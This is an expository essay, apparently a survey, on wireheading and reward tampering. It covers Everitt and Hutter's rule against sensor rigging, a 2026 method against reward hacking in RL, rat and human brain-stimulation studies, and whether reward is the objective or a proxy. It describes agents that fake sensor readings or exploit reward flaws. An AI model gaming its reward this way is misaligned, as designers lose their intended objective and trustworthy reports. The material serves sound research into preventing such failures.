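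Everitt and Hutter developed a version of value learning in which the agent uses the rewards it receives as evidence of the true utility function, and tries to maximise that function. A person, or a program acting for that person, looks at the state of the world and issues a reward equal to that state's true utility. The agent receives only what its sensor reports, which may differ from the reward issued.

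This is not enough to prevent wireheading. In Everitt and Hutter's chess example, the agent can bring about either a neutral position, worth 0, or a lost game. It assigns a 2/3 chance to losing being worth −1 and a 1/3 chance to losing being worth +1. If it loses deliberately and rigs its sensor to report +1, it will conclude from the report that losing is good and value the result at 1. It therefore prefers losing and wireheading to the neutral position. They prove that without further restrictions, an agent of this kind always behaves exactly like an ordinary reward maximiser.

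They therefore restrict its actions. The agent makes two predictions about each state that an action might lead to. One is how likely its sensor is to report each possible reward. The other is how likely each reward would be if the sensor were honest, given what the agent currently believes about the utility function. It may take the action only if the two predictions agree. After a loss with the sensor fixed, the sensor is certain to report +1, but the agent's beliefs give +1 a probability of only 1/3, so the rule forbids the action. Losing with an honest sensor is allowed, but has an expected value of:

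2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × (+1) = −1/3

The agent therefore chooses the neutral position. In general, under this rule the value of an action is:

value = Σ (probability of state s) × (probability of utility function u) × u(s)

The reported reward no longer appears in the formula, so the agent gains nothing by falsifying it. The agent can still learn from reward. Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking for milk in a fridge. Deciding to look should not change whether you think there is any milk, but seeing some should. They adapted the principle from Armstrong's work.

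The rule allows some forms of self-deception. In the chess example, the agent may fix its sensor at 0, because it learns nothing about which utility function is right from a report of 0 after a loss. For the same reason, it has no incentive to do so.

Everitt and Hutter tested the design in a toy world of 20 states, which combined five situations with four kinds of sensor. The sensor could be accurate, reverse the sign of the reward, or be stuck at −3 or at +3. The agent could go to any state. An ordinary reward maximiser always went to a state with the sensor stuck at +3. The restricted agent estimated how likely each of ten candidate utility functions was, and under most settings the rule allowed it to choose only states with an accurate sensor.

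The experiment confirms that the rule works when its conditions hold. The main condition is that the agent's two predictions already agree wherever the sensor is accurate. Everitt and Hutter met it by giving the agent two states where they knew the sensor was accurate, from which it could calculate the probabilities of the utility functions. They consider it an open problem to do this in a realistic setting. Their proof also covers only an agent that takes one action and receives one reward, but learning a utility function is useful because it can improve later actions.

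The list of candidate utility functions matters too. If it includes "whatever the sensor reports", no reward will count against that candidate, since it fits genuine and faked rewards equally well. Everitt and Hutter suggest that the agent might start by giving this candidate a probability too low to ever matter. This leaves open whether reward alone could teach an agent that its reward refers to something beyond the sensor.

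### Whether current training produces such agents

Most designs so far are mathematical, but Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, built the idea of judging changes by present values into two standard deep-learning algorithms. When their agent receives a reward that differs from what it expected, it makes two copies of itself and trains both for the same number of steps, one with the new experience and one without. It predicts how each copy would behave and scores that behaviour by its current estimate of what is rewarding. If the copy trained on the experience scores worse, the agent discards the experience.

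They tested this in four gridworlds and three robot simulations, each with a way to earn reward without doing the task. In their version of rocks and diamonds, a switch changes the reward for a rock from −1 to +10. The ordinary algorithms learned to exploit the flaws. The modified agents performed about as well at the intended tasks as agents trained on the true reward. The modification made training on the robot tasks 1.8 to 4.2 times slower.

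Looking ahead through many training steps was important. When the agent compared itself before and after a single step, it did not reliably avoid the hacks, because by the time one step visibly changed its behaviour, its estimates already favoured the hack. An agent that changes gradually can apparently drift into wireheading without ever making a change that it would reject at the time.

The method depends on the agent having roughly the right values before it gets a chance to cheat. In the gridworlds, Opryshko and colleagues first trained the agent on versions without the flaw that made cheating possible. For the robots, they used random movements, which were unlikely to trigger the flaw. In the one gridworld where they varied the amount of this early training, 300 steps were enough, but with none the agent did no better than the ordinary algorithm. A simpler method, which learned what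 was rewarding from the clean data and never revised it, also matched the agents trained on the true reward in five of the seven tasks. Much of the success therefore came from the clean data, although the simpler method failed badly where the early estimates contained errors.

The method still had trouble with faked observations. In one gridworld, the agent waters tomatoes but can also step into a bucket that makes every square look like a watered tomato. The method worked there only when the researchers gave the agent a model that tracked the real tomatoes. It also would not help with the boat that circled for points, because an agent that has learned to value the points has no reason to stop collecting them.

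Language models are further from these designs. A current-RF agent consults a reward function before it acts, and a designer can find that function in the code. Policy-gradient training produces a network with no such part, and whatever the network values is somewhere among its parameters. Everitt and colleagues set this problem aside because they study which objective to give an agent, not whether a trained network will adopt it. A network might still learn to judge plans by its present values, as Turner expects of his robot, but its designers would not have chosen those values or be able to read them from the parameters.

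## Does brain stimulation carry over to reinforcement learners?

An animal's values are hard to determine too. Olds and Milner's rats pressed a lever that sent current into their brains, but they could not report why. The usual explanation is that the current felt wonderful. Whether a machine with access to its own reward would behave the same way depends on what the current did to the rats and on how closely a learning program resembles a brain.

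### Rats at the lever

James Olds set out to study a part of the midbrain that controls sleep, but one of his electrodes missed its target in a rat's brain. Thompson (1999) reproduces Olds's account in *James Olds*. Whenever the rat went to corner A of a large box, Olds gave its brain a mild shock, and the rat kept going back there. Olds at first thought it was curious. The next day he rewarded each step towards corner B with a shock, and the rat got there within five minutes. Later he withheld food for 24 hours and put the rat on a T-shaped platform with mash at the end of both arms. The rat received the current halfway down the right arm, and it always stopped there and never went on to the food.

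In *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions*, Olds and Milner (1954) let rats deliver electric current to their own brains by pressing a lever. They recorded the share of 30-second intervals in which each rat responded at least once, with the current on and with it off. SimpleStudy's *Olds & Milner (1954) Positive Reinforcement Produced by Electrical Stimulation* lists the results for all 15 rats. The four with electrodes in the septal area, a forebrain region just above the hypothalamus, responded in 75–92% of intervals with the current on and 6–21% with it off. Two rats with electrodes in the medial geniculate never responded with the current on but responded in 21% and 31% of intervals with it off, so they were probably avoiding the current.

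These percentages measure how steadily a rat pressed, not how fast. Olds (1958), in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, gives hourly rates from later experiments:

| Electrode site | Presses per hour |
|---|---|
| Tegmentum, in the midbrain | up to 7,000 |
| Posterior hypothalamus | about 5,000 |
| Preoptic area | about 3,000 |
| Anterior hypothalamus | 400 to 1,100 |
| Anterior forebrain | about 200 |
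| Any site, no current, after the first hour | 5 or fewer |

In an early survey of 76 sites in the midbrain and forebrain, rats sought stimulation at 36, avoided it at 11 and showed neither response at the other 29.

A rat in a small box might get stuck in a loop of pressing the pedal. To check this, Olds put the pedal at the end of a maze. By the last day, hungry rats ran as fast for the current as other hungry rats ran for food. The rats running for current took over 100 seconds on their first run of day one, then about 50, 30 and 12 seconds on their first runs of the next three days. They had received no current since the day before, so a recent jolt could not have been driving them. But a recent jolt does make rats pursue the next one more vigorously, which *Dopamine and Beyond* (2022) calls the "priming effect".

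Rats also crossed a grid that shocked their feet to get from one lever to another. Well-fed rats endured far more painful shocks for brain stimulation than rats that had gone 24 hours without food endured for a meal. One rat with an electrode in the hypothalamus pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then resumed at the same rate. But a rat with a septal electrode seems to have become sated. It pressed 1,000 times when it had the lever for one hour a day, and only 1,000 times in total when it had the lever for 24 hours.

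These experiments show that animals learn to seek the current, remember where to get it and endure pain for it, but they don't show how the current felt.

### Stimulation or food

The best-known claim about such rats is that they will choose stimulation over food until they starve, and *Feasibility and Safety of Continuous and Chronic Bilateral Deep Brain Stimulation* recounts several studies in which they did. In experiments of this kind, food and stimulation were available together for only a limited time each day, so pressing one lever left less time to press the other.

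The researchers then stimulated their own rats continuously for up to six weeks. The rats lost weight at first, but their weight stabilised within one to three weeks and then rose. The researchers say this "unambiguously" refutes the idea that the rewarding effect of stimulation trumps the need to eat. The result does show that the current itself need not ruin an animal's health. But these rats received stimulation whatever they did and never had to give it up to eat, so the experiment does not refute the older results about choice.

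*Brain Stimulation Reward Supports More Consistent and Accurate Rodent Decision-Making* (McMurray, Conway and Roitman, 2017) provides stronger evidence against the popular picture. The rats distinguished between different frequencies of stimulation better than between different numbers of sugar pellets, and chose the larger reward more consistently when the reward was stimulation. Yet when they had to choose between stimulation and sugar, they either preferred the sugar or showed no clear preference. Apparently, a directly triggered reward signal can be strong enough to keep an animal working even if the animal doesn't prefer it to sugar.

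### Patients with a switch

Unlike rats, people can describe what stimulation is like. Around 1970, the New Orleans psychiatrist Robert Heath implanted electrodes in a 24-year-old man, patient B-19, to treat his depression and "cure" him of homosexuality. According to Scientific American's *New Pleasure Circuit Found in the Brain*, the man pressed his button about 1,500 times in a three-hour session and protested vigorously when it ended. Heath reported that the stimulation gave him "feelings of pleasure, alertness, and warmth (goodwill)". In the BBC's *The science of addiction*, the neuroscientist Kent Berridge describes the effect as strong sexual arousal, and B-19 also felt a compulsion to masturbate. Arousal can be pleasant, but it also makes a person want something more, which may be why the man kept pressing.

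*Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues, 1986) described a 48-year-old woman with an electrode in her thalamus that gave her erotic sensations. Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008) quotes the account at length. At her worst she stimulated herself all day, neglected her family and her hygiene, and developed an ulcer on the finger that turned the dial. She often tampered with the device to make the current stronger. At times she begged others to limit her access to it, then demanded it back after a short break. In the last two years, her compulsive use came with frequent attacks of anxiety and almost complete inactivity.

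She clearly craved the stimulation, and the erotic sensations suggest that she also got some pleasure from it, but her life was nothing like the contented evenings of Smart's electrode operator. The clearest report of pleasure is in *Rewiring reward in addiction* (2026), a review that describes intense, heroin-like euphoria in heroin-dependent patients stimulated during surgery. But a patient may keep pressing out of pleasure, craving or both, and we can't tell which from the number of presses.

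### "Wanting" without "liking"

Berridge and his colleague Terry Robinson distinguish between "liking", the pleasure reaction to a reward, and "wanting", the pull that rewards and their cues exert on behaviour. Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, say they once accepted the common view that dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, produces pleasure. Experiments on taste changed their minds.

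Rats lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, much as human infants do. When researchers removed 98–99% of the dopamine from two of the areas involved in reward, the rats stopped eating, drinking or pursuing any other reward. But they licked their lips as usual when somebody put a sweet solution in their mouths. Stimulating the dopamine system made rats pursue food more without making them "like" it more. People with Parkinson's disease, which depletes dopamine, gave normal ratings to sugar and milkshakes even when they were apathetic about rewards.

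"Wanting" can also occur without conscious desire. In one experiment, cocaine users could press one button for a dose of cocaine too low for them to feel, or another for salt water. They said both buttons were worthless, but they pressed the cocaine button more, often while insisting that they were trying both equally.

According to *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry* (2022), researchers came to agree that dopamine neurons are crucial to self-stimulation. If Robinson and Berridge are right about dopamine, Olds and Milner's rats may have been driven mostly by craving. Anatomy makes this more likely. Berridge and Kringelbach (2015), in *Pleasure systems in the brain*, attribute "wanting" to a large, widely distributed system and "liking" to a few small hotspots, which an electrode could easily miss. But an electrode excites every kind of cell near its tip, so it may also produce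 some pleasure.

Optogenetics lets researchers stimulate neurons more selectively, by making chosen neurons sensitive to light and then activating them with a laser through an optical fibre. In *Operant Self-Stimulation of Dopamine Neurons in the Substantia Nigra* (2013), mice learned to press a lever that activated only dopamine neurons. When the researchers swapped the working lever with a dummy, the three mice they tested switched to the new working lever. Mice in *Phasic excitation of ventral tegmental dopamine neurons* (2014) also learned quickly to press for this stimulation, and soon pressed less after it stopped. Activity in dopamine neurons is therefore enough to reinforce an action, whether or not the animal enjoys it.

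Not every animal keeps stimulating its brain when doing so also brings pain. *Superior colliculus modulates the compulsion in a model of addiction with foot-shock* (2026) describes mice that poked their noses into a hole to activate their dopamine neurons. Every third stimulation then came with a shock to the feet, for an hour a day over three days. Some mice carried on, while others soon cut back. Before the punishment began, the two groups had been willing to work about equally hard for a stimulation, so the strength of "wanting", at least on that measure, does not explain why they later differed. The paper suggests that the animals' history of self-stimulation may play a part.

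### Reinforcement without its usual cause

The comparison between rats and programs is most accurate at the moment of reinforcement. When a lever press delivers current to a rat's brain, the rat becomes more likely to press again. In a policy-gradient update, a reward above the baseline makes the agent more likely to repeat the action it has just taken. Neither effect depends on whether anything useful happened. The rat has found no food, and the can robot's score may have gone up because of a faulty sensor. The experiments therefore support the modest claim, which requires no assumption about pleasure, that a system that learns by reinforcement can acquire a strong habit of triggering the reinforcement directly.

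However, a program usually has a single reward number, and it is not clear that a brain does. Olds found sites where rats pressed the lever faster when they were hungry and others where their response depended on testosterone. One castrated rat pressed for 15 microamperes after testosterone injections, but when its testosterone was low it would not press even for 55. Olds concluded that the reward system has separate parts that serve different drives. But Berridge and Kringelbach note that brain scans show similar circuits at work in very different pleasures, which suggests that the brain has a common currency for them. A rat that chooses between current and sugar must also be comparing them somehow. Still, if some electrodes reach only one part of the system, a rat's behaviour at the lever is a poor guide to what an agent would do with control of its entire reward.

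### A reward or a prediction error?

Dopamine neurons often respond more strongly to a cue that predicts a reward than to the reward itself, as Robinson and Berridge mention. This is odd behaviour for a reward signal, but it is what one would expect of a prediction error, a quantity that many reinforcement-learning algorithms use to improve their forecasts. Leaving out the discounting of later rewards, it is:

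prediction error = reward + V(next state) − V(present state)

V is the total reward that the learner expects from a state onwards. Suppose a light comes on at unpredictable times and a drop of juice worth 1 always follows. At first the light has a value of 0, so the error is 0 when it comes on and 1 when the juice arrives. After training, the light has a value of 1. The error is now 1 when the light comes on and 0 when the juice arrives, because the learner expected the juice. If the juice doesn't come, the error is −1. Many neuroscientists interpret the brief bursts and pauses of dopamine neurons, their "phasic" activity, as this error.

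On that interpretation, an electrode or laser that activates dopamine neurons may not be supplying a reward at all. It may be supplying the error. The difference is large, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose that pressing a lever starts with a value of 0 and that each press changes this value by a tenth of the error. If the current acts as a reward of 1, the error shrinks as the rat comes to expect it. If the current sets the error to +1 every time, the rat can never learn to expect it:

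| Presses | Value if the current is a reward of 1 | Value if the current is an error of +1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.65 | 1 |
| 50 | 0.99 | 5 |
| 200 | 1.00 | 20 |

In the last column, the lever keeps seeming better than expected, and its value climbs for as long as the rat presses. McMurray and colleagues' rats count against the simplest version of this account, which predicts that with enough stimulation, they should eventually have chosen it over any amount of sugar. But even a weaker version would make the rat a poor comparison for a program that overwrites its reward, because the program's forecasts would soon settle at the new, higher reward. Its value estimates would keep climbing only if something interfered with the learning update itself. A planner that maximizes reward has no reason to do that, because a large prediction error means only that its forecast was wrong.

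Robinson and Berridge argue instead that dopamine makes a reward or its cue attractive in the moment, which would explain why a rat runs harder just after a jolt of stimulation. The reward in policy-gradient training changes the network's parameters after the action. It has no such immediate effect unless the designers also feed it to the network as an input.

### Feeling, learning and foresight

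A reward number need not come with any feeling. Even in people, reinforcement can occur without pleasure, as the cocaine users showed. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (Berridge, 2018) argues that emotional reactions can affect behaviour without anyone feeling them. In one experiment it describes, thirsty people saw happy faces too briefly to notice them. They then poured and drank more of a fruit drink than people who had seen neutral faces, although their reported mood had not changed. If a reinforcing signal can work in people without a conscious feeling, finding one in a program is no evidence that the program enjoys it. Whether some AI system might have feelings is a separate question, which the lever experiments do not help to answer.

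Discoveries about dopamine matter less to the hedonist's argument than people often assume, because Smart simply stipulated that his electrode operator enjoyed himself. But a hedonist has no reason to recommend a device that makes people crave the next press without enjoying it. The rats may have kept pressing out of craving alone, so their persistence is weak evidence that a real electrode would produce the enjoyment Smart imagined.

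Rats also keep learning while they use the lever. When Olds turned off the current after half an hour, his first rat pressed about seven more times and then went to sleep. Many AI models stop learning when their training ends. If somebody wrote a huge number into the memory that had stored such a model's reward during training, its parameters would not change, and it would act as before unless it could observe the number and already had a goal that depended on it. Reinforcement can therefore gradually build a wireheading habit, as it did in the rats, only while a system is still learning.

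The rats also had help finding the lever. Olds placed it so that an animal would step on it whenever it looked out of the only opening in the box, which happened about 25 times in the first hour even without current. An agent that would try tampering only once in a million episodes is in a very different situation. The experiments show what happens after a learner has found its reward channel, but they provide little evidence about how likely it is to find it.

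A planner that foresees the results of tampering is closer to a person who hears about the electrodes, understands what they do and asks for the operation than to the rats that ran straight through the maze. The rats remembered a reward they had already had, so they do not illustrate the danger of such a planner.

### Electrodes and false observations

An electrode does not change what the subject perceives. The rat can still see the box and smell the mash, and B-19 knew that he was pressing a button. A machine does the equivalent when it overwrites its reward signal while its observations stay accurate, as Ring and Orseau's reward agent does with the delusion box. Nozick's experience machine instead falsifies what the user perceives, so it resembles the fake diamonds on the gridworld camera.

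The camera parallel is closest when the user remembers entering the tank. In Nozick's later version the user forgets, so the machine corrupts beliefs as well as observations. Hibbard's remedy bases utility on the agent's model of the world. This gives an agent a reason to stay out of either version, because it can foresee that the novel will never exist. But once an agent has entered and forgotten, its model would include a finished novel, and the same utility function would give it no reason to leave.

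The distinction also limits what we can learn from the electrode experiments. The stimulation bypasses the senses, so the results don't show whether an animal would accept a convincing imitation of food or company. Similarly, people who refuse the experience machine might still be unable to resist a current that made them crave more stimulation.

### Refusing the switch

A current-RF agent's refusal to change its reward function resembles the dismay that Smart expected people to feel at the prospect of the electrodes. The human case supports the design in this respect, because it shows that a mind can predict its own later satisfaction and still reject it without being mistaken about the facts.

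The support is limited, because the agent's present function alone determines what it does, whereas a person's considered judgement competes with urges. Portenoy's patient sometimes judged her stimulation as Smart's readers would and asked for help to restrict it, but then demanded the device back. Robinson and Berridge describe the same conflict in addicts, whose urges can persist despite a sincere desire to quit. This kind of "wanting" does not replace a person's earlier values with new ones, and the woman still seems to have cared about what she was losing.

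This complicates Turner's prediction that a robot which cares about trash would refuse to press its reward button. The prediction is reasonable if the robot's goals control its actions. But if training has also given it a separate, strong habit of pressing, the robot might press the button even though it objects to the result. No one has shown that artificial networks develop such conflicts as people do, but the patients are a reason not to assume that good values alone would stop a robot from pressing.

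### The rat that starves

The rat experiments don't support the prediction that a wireheaded machine would guard its reward channel, because a rat that starves at the lever is bad at maximising its reward. Suppose a rat has one hour a day when both food and brain stimulation are available, and it presses the lever 2,000 times an hour. It loses about 333 stimulations by eating for ten minutes, but 2,000 for each day of life it loses to starvation. A rat that planned to maximise its lifetime stimulation would therefore stop to eat.

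Ring and Orseau's reward agent would do the same. People do try to keep the stimulation going. Heath's patient protested when his session ended, and Portenoy's demanded her stimulator back. But both patients could already plan, so the stimulation did not give them that ability.

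## When is the reward the objective, and when a proxy for it?

Whether wireheading is a failure depends on what the reward was for. A robot that raises a number meant to measure clean floors has achieved nothing if the floors are still dirty. A hedonist, however, would say that Smart's electrode operator has succeeded, because his pleasure was the goal. In almost every artificial system, the number that reaches the learning algorithm is a proxy. The reward function that produces the number can match the designer's objective exactly, but it rarely does outside games.

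### A test and three cases

A reward signal is a proxy if its designer would mind a change in the world that left the signal the same, but not a change in the signal that left the world the same. If the designer would mind only the change in the signal, it is the objective. In both cases, the designer has to mind the change for its own sake. A wrong reward during training also teaches the wrong behaviour, so it is best to imagine both changes happening after training has ended.

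A chess program might receive 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. If a fault records the wrong number, the designer still cares only whether the program won, so the delivered number is a proxy even in chess. The reward function, read as a specification, matches the designer's objective because it assigns 1 to exactly those final positions in which the program has won. Nobody can change the result while keeping the specified reward the same. Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, uses chess as the example of a domain where a designer can write down the player's preferences exactly. But if the designer wanted instructive games for beginners, even the specification would be a proxy, because the designer would object to some of the wins.

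If a cleaning robot is rewarded whenever its camera sees no dirt, the reward is a proxy for a clean floor. A cover over the lens keeps the reward at its maximum while the floor gets dirtier, because the reward function, even as written, refers to images rather than floors. The designer could instead specify a reward of 1 when the floor is clean. That states the objective, but something still has to measure cleanliness. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) describes a kitchen robot with a reward signal for cleanliness and suggests in a footnote that occasional human inspection could supply it, but an inspector can also overlook dirt. Chess avoids this difficulty because the computer that runs the game can also determine exactly who has won.

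Developers of language models often collect people's choices between pairs of answers, train a second model to predict those choices, and use that model's score as the reward. The score is a proxy for people's approval, because a developer would mind if an answer scored well but people disliked it. Approval is itself a proxy for something like useful and true answers, since most developers would also mind if people approved of a false answer.

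Choices are also ambiguous evidence of what people want. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, imagine an assistant that sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. If she enjoys vegetables, the assistant should cook them more often, but if she dislikes them and eats them for her health, it should look for healthier ice cream.

The answer also depends on whether we mean the agent's objective or its designers'. AIXI chooses actions only by the reward it expects from them, so the signal is its objective, even if its designers meant it as a proxy.

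### Can a reward express any goal?

Sutton's reward hypothesis, which Taha's *Unraveling the reward hypothesis* dates to 2004, holds that every goal amounts to maximising some expected total of rewards. If so, a suitable reward function exists for any objective a designer might have, but the designer may not be able to find it, and the hardware may not deliver the function's output faithfully.

Silver and colleagues make a different claim, that maximising reward is enough to produce intelligence. A squirrel that minimises hunger needs to recognise nuts, remember where it buried them and deceive thieves, so one simple reward can require many abilities. They think almost any reward would produce intelligence in a rich enough world. An agent that receives 1 for each round pebble might eventually learn about tides, persuade people to help, and found a corporation to collect pebbles. If they are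 right, an agent's intelligence isn't evidence that its reward was well chosen, since the pebble collector would be as capable as an agent whose reward matched what its designers wanted.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out when Sutton's hypothesis is true. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories, meaning sequences of observations and actions, and between gambles over histories. Four of their conditions come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice:

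- **Completeness:** for any two gambles, the person prefers one or is indifferent.
- **Transitivity:** preferences do not go round in circles.
- **Independence:** someone who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin flip between an apple and chocolate to the same flip between a banana and chocolate.
- **Continuity:** if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

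Anyone who meets these conditions ranks gambles by the expected value of some utility function, u. A reward function then follows almost trivially, because the designer can pay the agent at each step whatever that step added to the utility:

reward for step t after history h = u(h followed by t) − u(h)

The catch is that computing this payment may require a memory of everything that has happened. Reinforcement learning normally uses a Markov reward, which depends only on the agent's latest experience. For that, Bowling and colleagues need a fifth condition, which they call temporal γ-indifference. In terms of utility, it is:

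u(t followed by A) − u(t followed by B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)]

Here A and B are possible futures and γ(t) is a number from 0 to 1. Putting the same experience before both futures may shrink the difference between them but must not otherwise change how they compare. If A is worth 10, B is worth 4, and γ(t) is 0.5, the difference falls from 6 to 3. Bowling and colleagues proved that a Markov reward, with later rewards discounted by γ, can represent preferences if and only if the preferences meet all five conditions. They also published a version of the theorem in the proof-checking language Lean.

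The theorem covers fewer goals than it may seem to, because its basic version defines a goal over the agent's own observations and actions. If the same actions lead to the same observations whether the floor is clean or only looks clean, no goal of this kind can favour the clean floor. Bowling and colleagues also give a version based on what the designer observes, which may be more than the agent can see. The designer can then prefer an uncovered lens, but only if they can tell whether the lens is covered. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* removes the restriction to observations by letting reward depend on things the agent never perceives, much as someone may donate to a malaria charity without seeing the result.

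### Goals that a reward leaves out

People can also reject the conditions. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a reward function cannot represent a goal that treats some outcomes as incomparable. Someone who has no view on whether a given gain in justice is worth a given loss of mercy is not indifferent between accepting the trade and refusing it, but if each option is assigned a single number, either one scores higher or the two are equal.

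Continuity rules out absolute priorities. Suppose a designer wants a robot to clean as many rooms as possible without ever risking a broken vase to do so. With a reward of 1 per room and a penalty of 1,000 per vase, the robot will accept a risk of just under one in a thousand to clean one more room. A larger penalty lowers that risk but never brings it to zero. Many designers would accept some risk if they thought about it, so the example may show only that they overstated their goal. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) nevertheless objects to Silver and colleagues' preference for a single number over methods that keep several objectives separate.

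The only obstacle to expressing some other goals as a Markov reward is that such a reward has no memory. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) imagine a designer who decides what she wants and then looks for a Markov reward that will get a learning agent to do it. They proved that for some tasks no such reward exists. Their smallest interesting example has two states and two actions, and the agent must choose a different action in each state.

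Suppose a robot goes back and forth between two rooms and puts up a red or a blue sign on each visit. Alice wants the rooms to have different colours but doesn't care which room is red. A Markov reward here consists of four numbers, one for each colour in each room: red₁, blue₁, red₂ and blue₂. Leaving out discounting, the totals for a round trip satisfy:

(red₁ + blue₂) + (blue₁ + red₂) = (red₁ + red₂) + (blue₁ + blue₂)

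The left side is the total reward for the two acceptable policies, and the right side is the total for the two unacceptable ones. If both acceptable policies earn the maximum, the unacceptable ones must earn it too, so no choice of the four numbers expresses what Alice wants.

Such tasks are not rare. Abel and colleagues studied small environments, usually with four states and three actions, and sampled 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no reward that made exactly those policies optimal. But the sign task is easy to fix by including the colour of the last sign in the robot's state, so that Alice can give it a reward of 1 whenever the colour changes. Bowling and colleagues note that later work by Abel and others similarly resolves the original example by enlarging the state.

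Abel and colleagues proved that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments even if no single reward suits all of them. A reward that exactly expresses the objective in the training environment may therefore be only a proxy for it in the environment where the agent is used.

### Rewards that differ on purpose

Designers who can state their objective exactly may still do better to reward something else. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) defines the optimal reward function as the one that leads a particular learner to the highest expected fitness across a range of environments. Fitness is the measure of success we care about, and the learner need not receive it as reward.

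Singh and colleagues simulated an animal on a 6-by-6 grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rose by one for each step it was not hungry. Water added nothing to fitness, but a thirsty animal could not eat, and after a drink it had a 10% chance of becoming thirsty again at each step. They tried 3,240 reward functions over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. Every function that beat the best fitness-based reward penalised thirst. The best one gave −0.05 to an animal that was hungry and thirsty and −0.01 to one that was only hungry. The size of this difference mattered, because some functions made relief from thirst so rewarding that the animal drank when it should have been eating.

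In another experiment, food was available only in closed boxes, and only in the second half of the animal's life. The best reward function made opening a box slightly rewarding in itself. The animal therefore practised on empty boxes for 10,000 steps and could feed itself as soon as food appeared, whereas an animal rewarded only for fitness still had to learn how.

By the earlier test, thirst and open boxes are proxies. If the animal ate as many meals but was thirsty more of the time, its fitness would be the same. But a reward for drinking helps the animal learn to eat, because the reward comes much sooner than the meal that drinking makes possible.

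Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, argue that such rewards help because real agents are limited. They simulated a bird that hunts for worms at the ends of three corridors. The designer wants it to eat as many worms as possible. In one version, the bird cannot see a worm until it reaches it, and it plans with a model that cannot keep track of where it has already looked. Sorg and colleagues compared the designer's own reward with a mixture that mainly rewarded actions the bird had not tried recently:

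| Agent | Worms eaten per step |
|---|---|
| Acts at random | 0.0060 |
| Receives the designer's own reward | 0.0000086 |
| Receives the best mixture | 0.0745 |
| Has a model that tracks where it has looked | 0.1153 |

The bird did far worse with the designer's own reward than it would have by moving at random. A different reward also helped in a version where the bird could see the worm but plan only a few steps ahead. The advantage disappeared once the bird could plan eight steps ahead, enough to reach a worm from anywhere. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent without limits never needs a reward other than the designer's.

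Marklund and colleagues show how rewarding a means to a goal can go badly wrong. In their example, an agent spends most of its time in a common state with a reward of 0. From there it can reach an intermediate state with a reward of -1, and one step later a goal with a large reward, after which it returns to the common state. Suppose the goal's reward is 200 and the agent has a 1% chance of leaving the common state at each step. A full cycle takes 102 steps on average, so the best policy averages a reward of 199/102, or about 1.95, per step.

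Now suppose the designer gives the agent a reward of 10 for reaching the intermediate state, as encouragement. Under this reward, completing the cycle earns about 2.06 per step, but staying in the intermediate state earns 10, so the agent stays there and never returns to the goal. By the designer's true measure, it loses 1 at every step, the worst possible average.

A designer can add the bonus unintentionally. When people compare short clips of behaviour, they tend to prefer the clip that ends closer to success, and standard methods can wrongly treat this preference as a reward. Marklund and colleagues cite an agent trained on the video game Montezuma's Revenge with a reward of this kind. It had to climb a ladder on the way to a key, but it stayed at the top rung.

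The two lines of work are compatible. Singh and colleagues chose their rewards by measuring fitness over whole lifetimes, so a reward that kept the animal drinking forever would have scored badly. Marklund and colleagues consider an agent that fully optimises a reward nobody has checked this way. Sorg and colleagues searched for a new reward at each planning depth, so they did not measure the effect of keeping the same reward as an agent improves. Marklund and colleagues' example suggests that a bonus that helps a weak agent find its goal could later give a stronger agent a reason to stop before reaching it.

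### What plays the part of reward in an animal?

Singh and colleagues compare fitness to a designer's objective, but evolution has no preferences, so we must apply the test to something that does, most obviously the animal. We then have to decide whether the animal is trying to obtain its reward signals.

In *Evidentialism about Reward* (2026), the philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx rejects two common accounts of what reward is. On the "nativist" view, reward is the signal that food, sex and injury trigger innately. This fits the learning algorithms well, but it implies that love and science are only means to more of the signal, and that the best life would be spent pressing a button that triggers it. On the "goal-based" view, reward is the achievement of whatever a person has come to want for its own sake, such as proving a theorem or seeing their children flourish. But people acquire such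 goals, presumably by learning, and learning seems to need an existing target.

In standard reinforcement learning, an agent learns from reward and also tries to maximise it. De Font-Reaulx's alternative, evidentialism, separates these two roles. The mind still learns from reward signals, but it treats them as evidence about a hidden quantity, "basic value", which it represents and tries to maximise. De Font-Reaulx compares this to sight, where we use signals from the retina to estimate how far away an object is. On this view, an artificially produced reward signal is misleading evidence, like an optical illusion, and an agent that knows the signal's source can discount it. Information other than reward can also change what we want. For example, someone may want a doughnut less after reading that it contains 600 calories.

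This would explain why people who understand the electrodes might refuse them, but it fits the patients with implants less well. Portenoy's patient knew where her sensations came from and kept turning the dial. De Font-Reaulx could reply that some illusions also persist after we understand them, but we can usually stop acting on those, and she could not. Her case does not refute his claim that an evidentialist agent would not wirehead, because that claim is explicitly about a rational agent. But her behavior suggests that human motivation is only partly evidentialist.

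Sripada, in *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, defends a view closer to the standard model. On this view, the reward function is an agent's "North Star", which biology or a designer fixes in advance and learning cannot revise. Sripada still distinguishes the signal in the head from its object in the world. A child who watches the Detroit Lions with Dad and friends may become attached to the team, which then becomes a source of reward signals. A fan would presumably mind discovering that a celebrated win had been faked, even if the broadcast had produced the same signals, so by the same test the signal is a proxy for the fan too. A hedonist could answer, as Silverstein does, that pleasure taught the fan to care about real wins.

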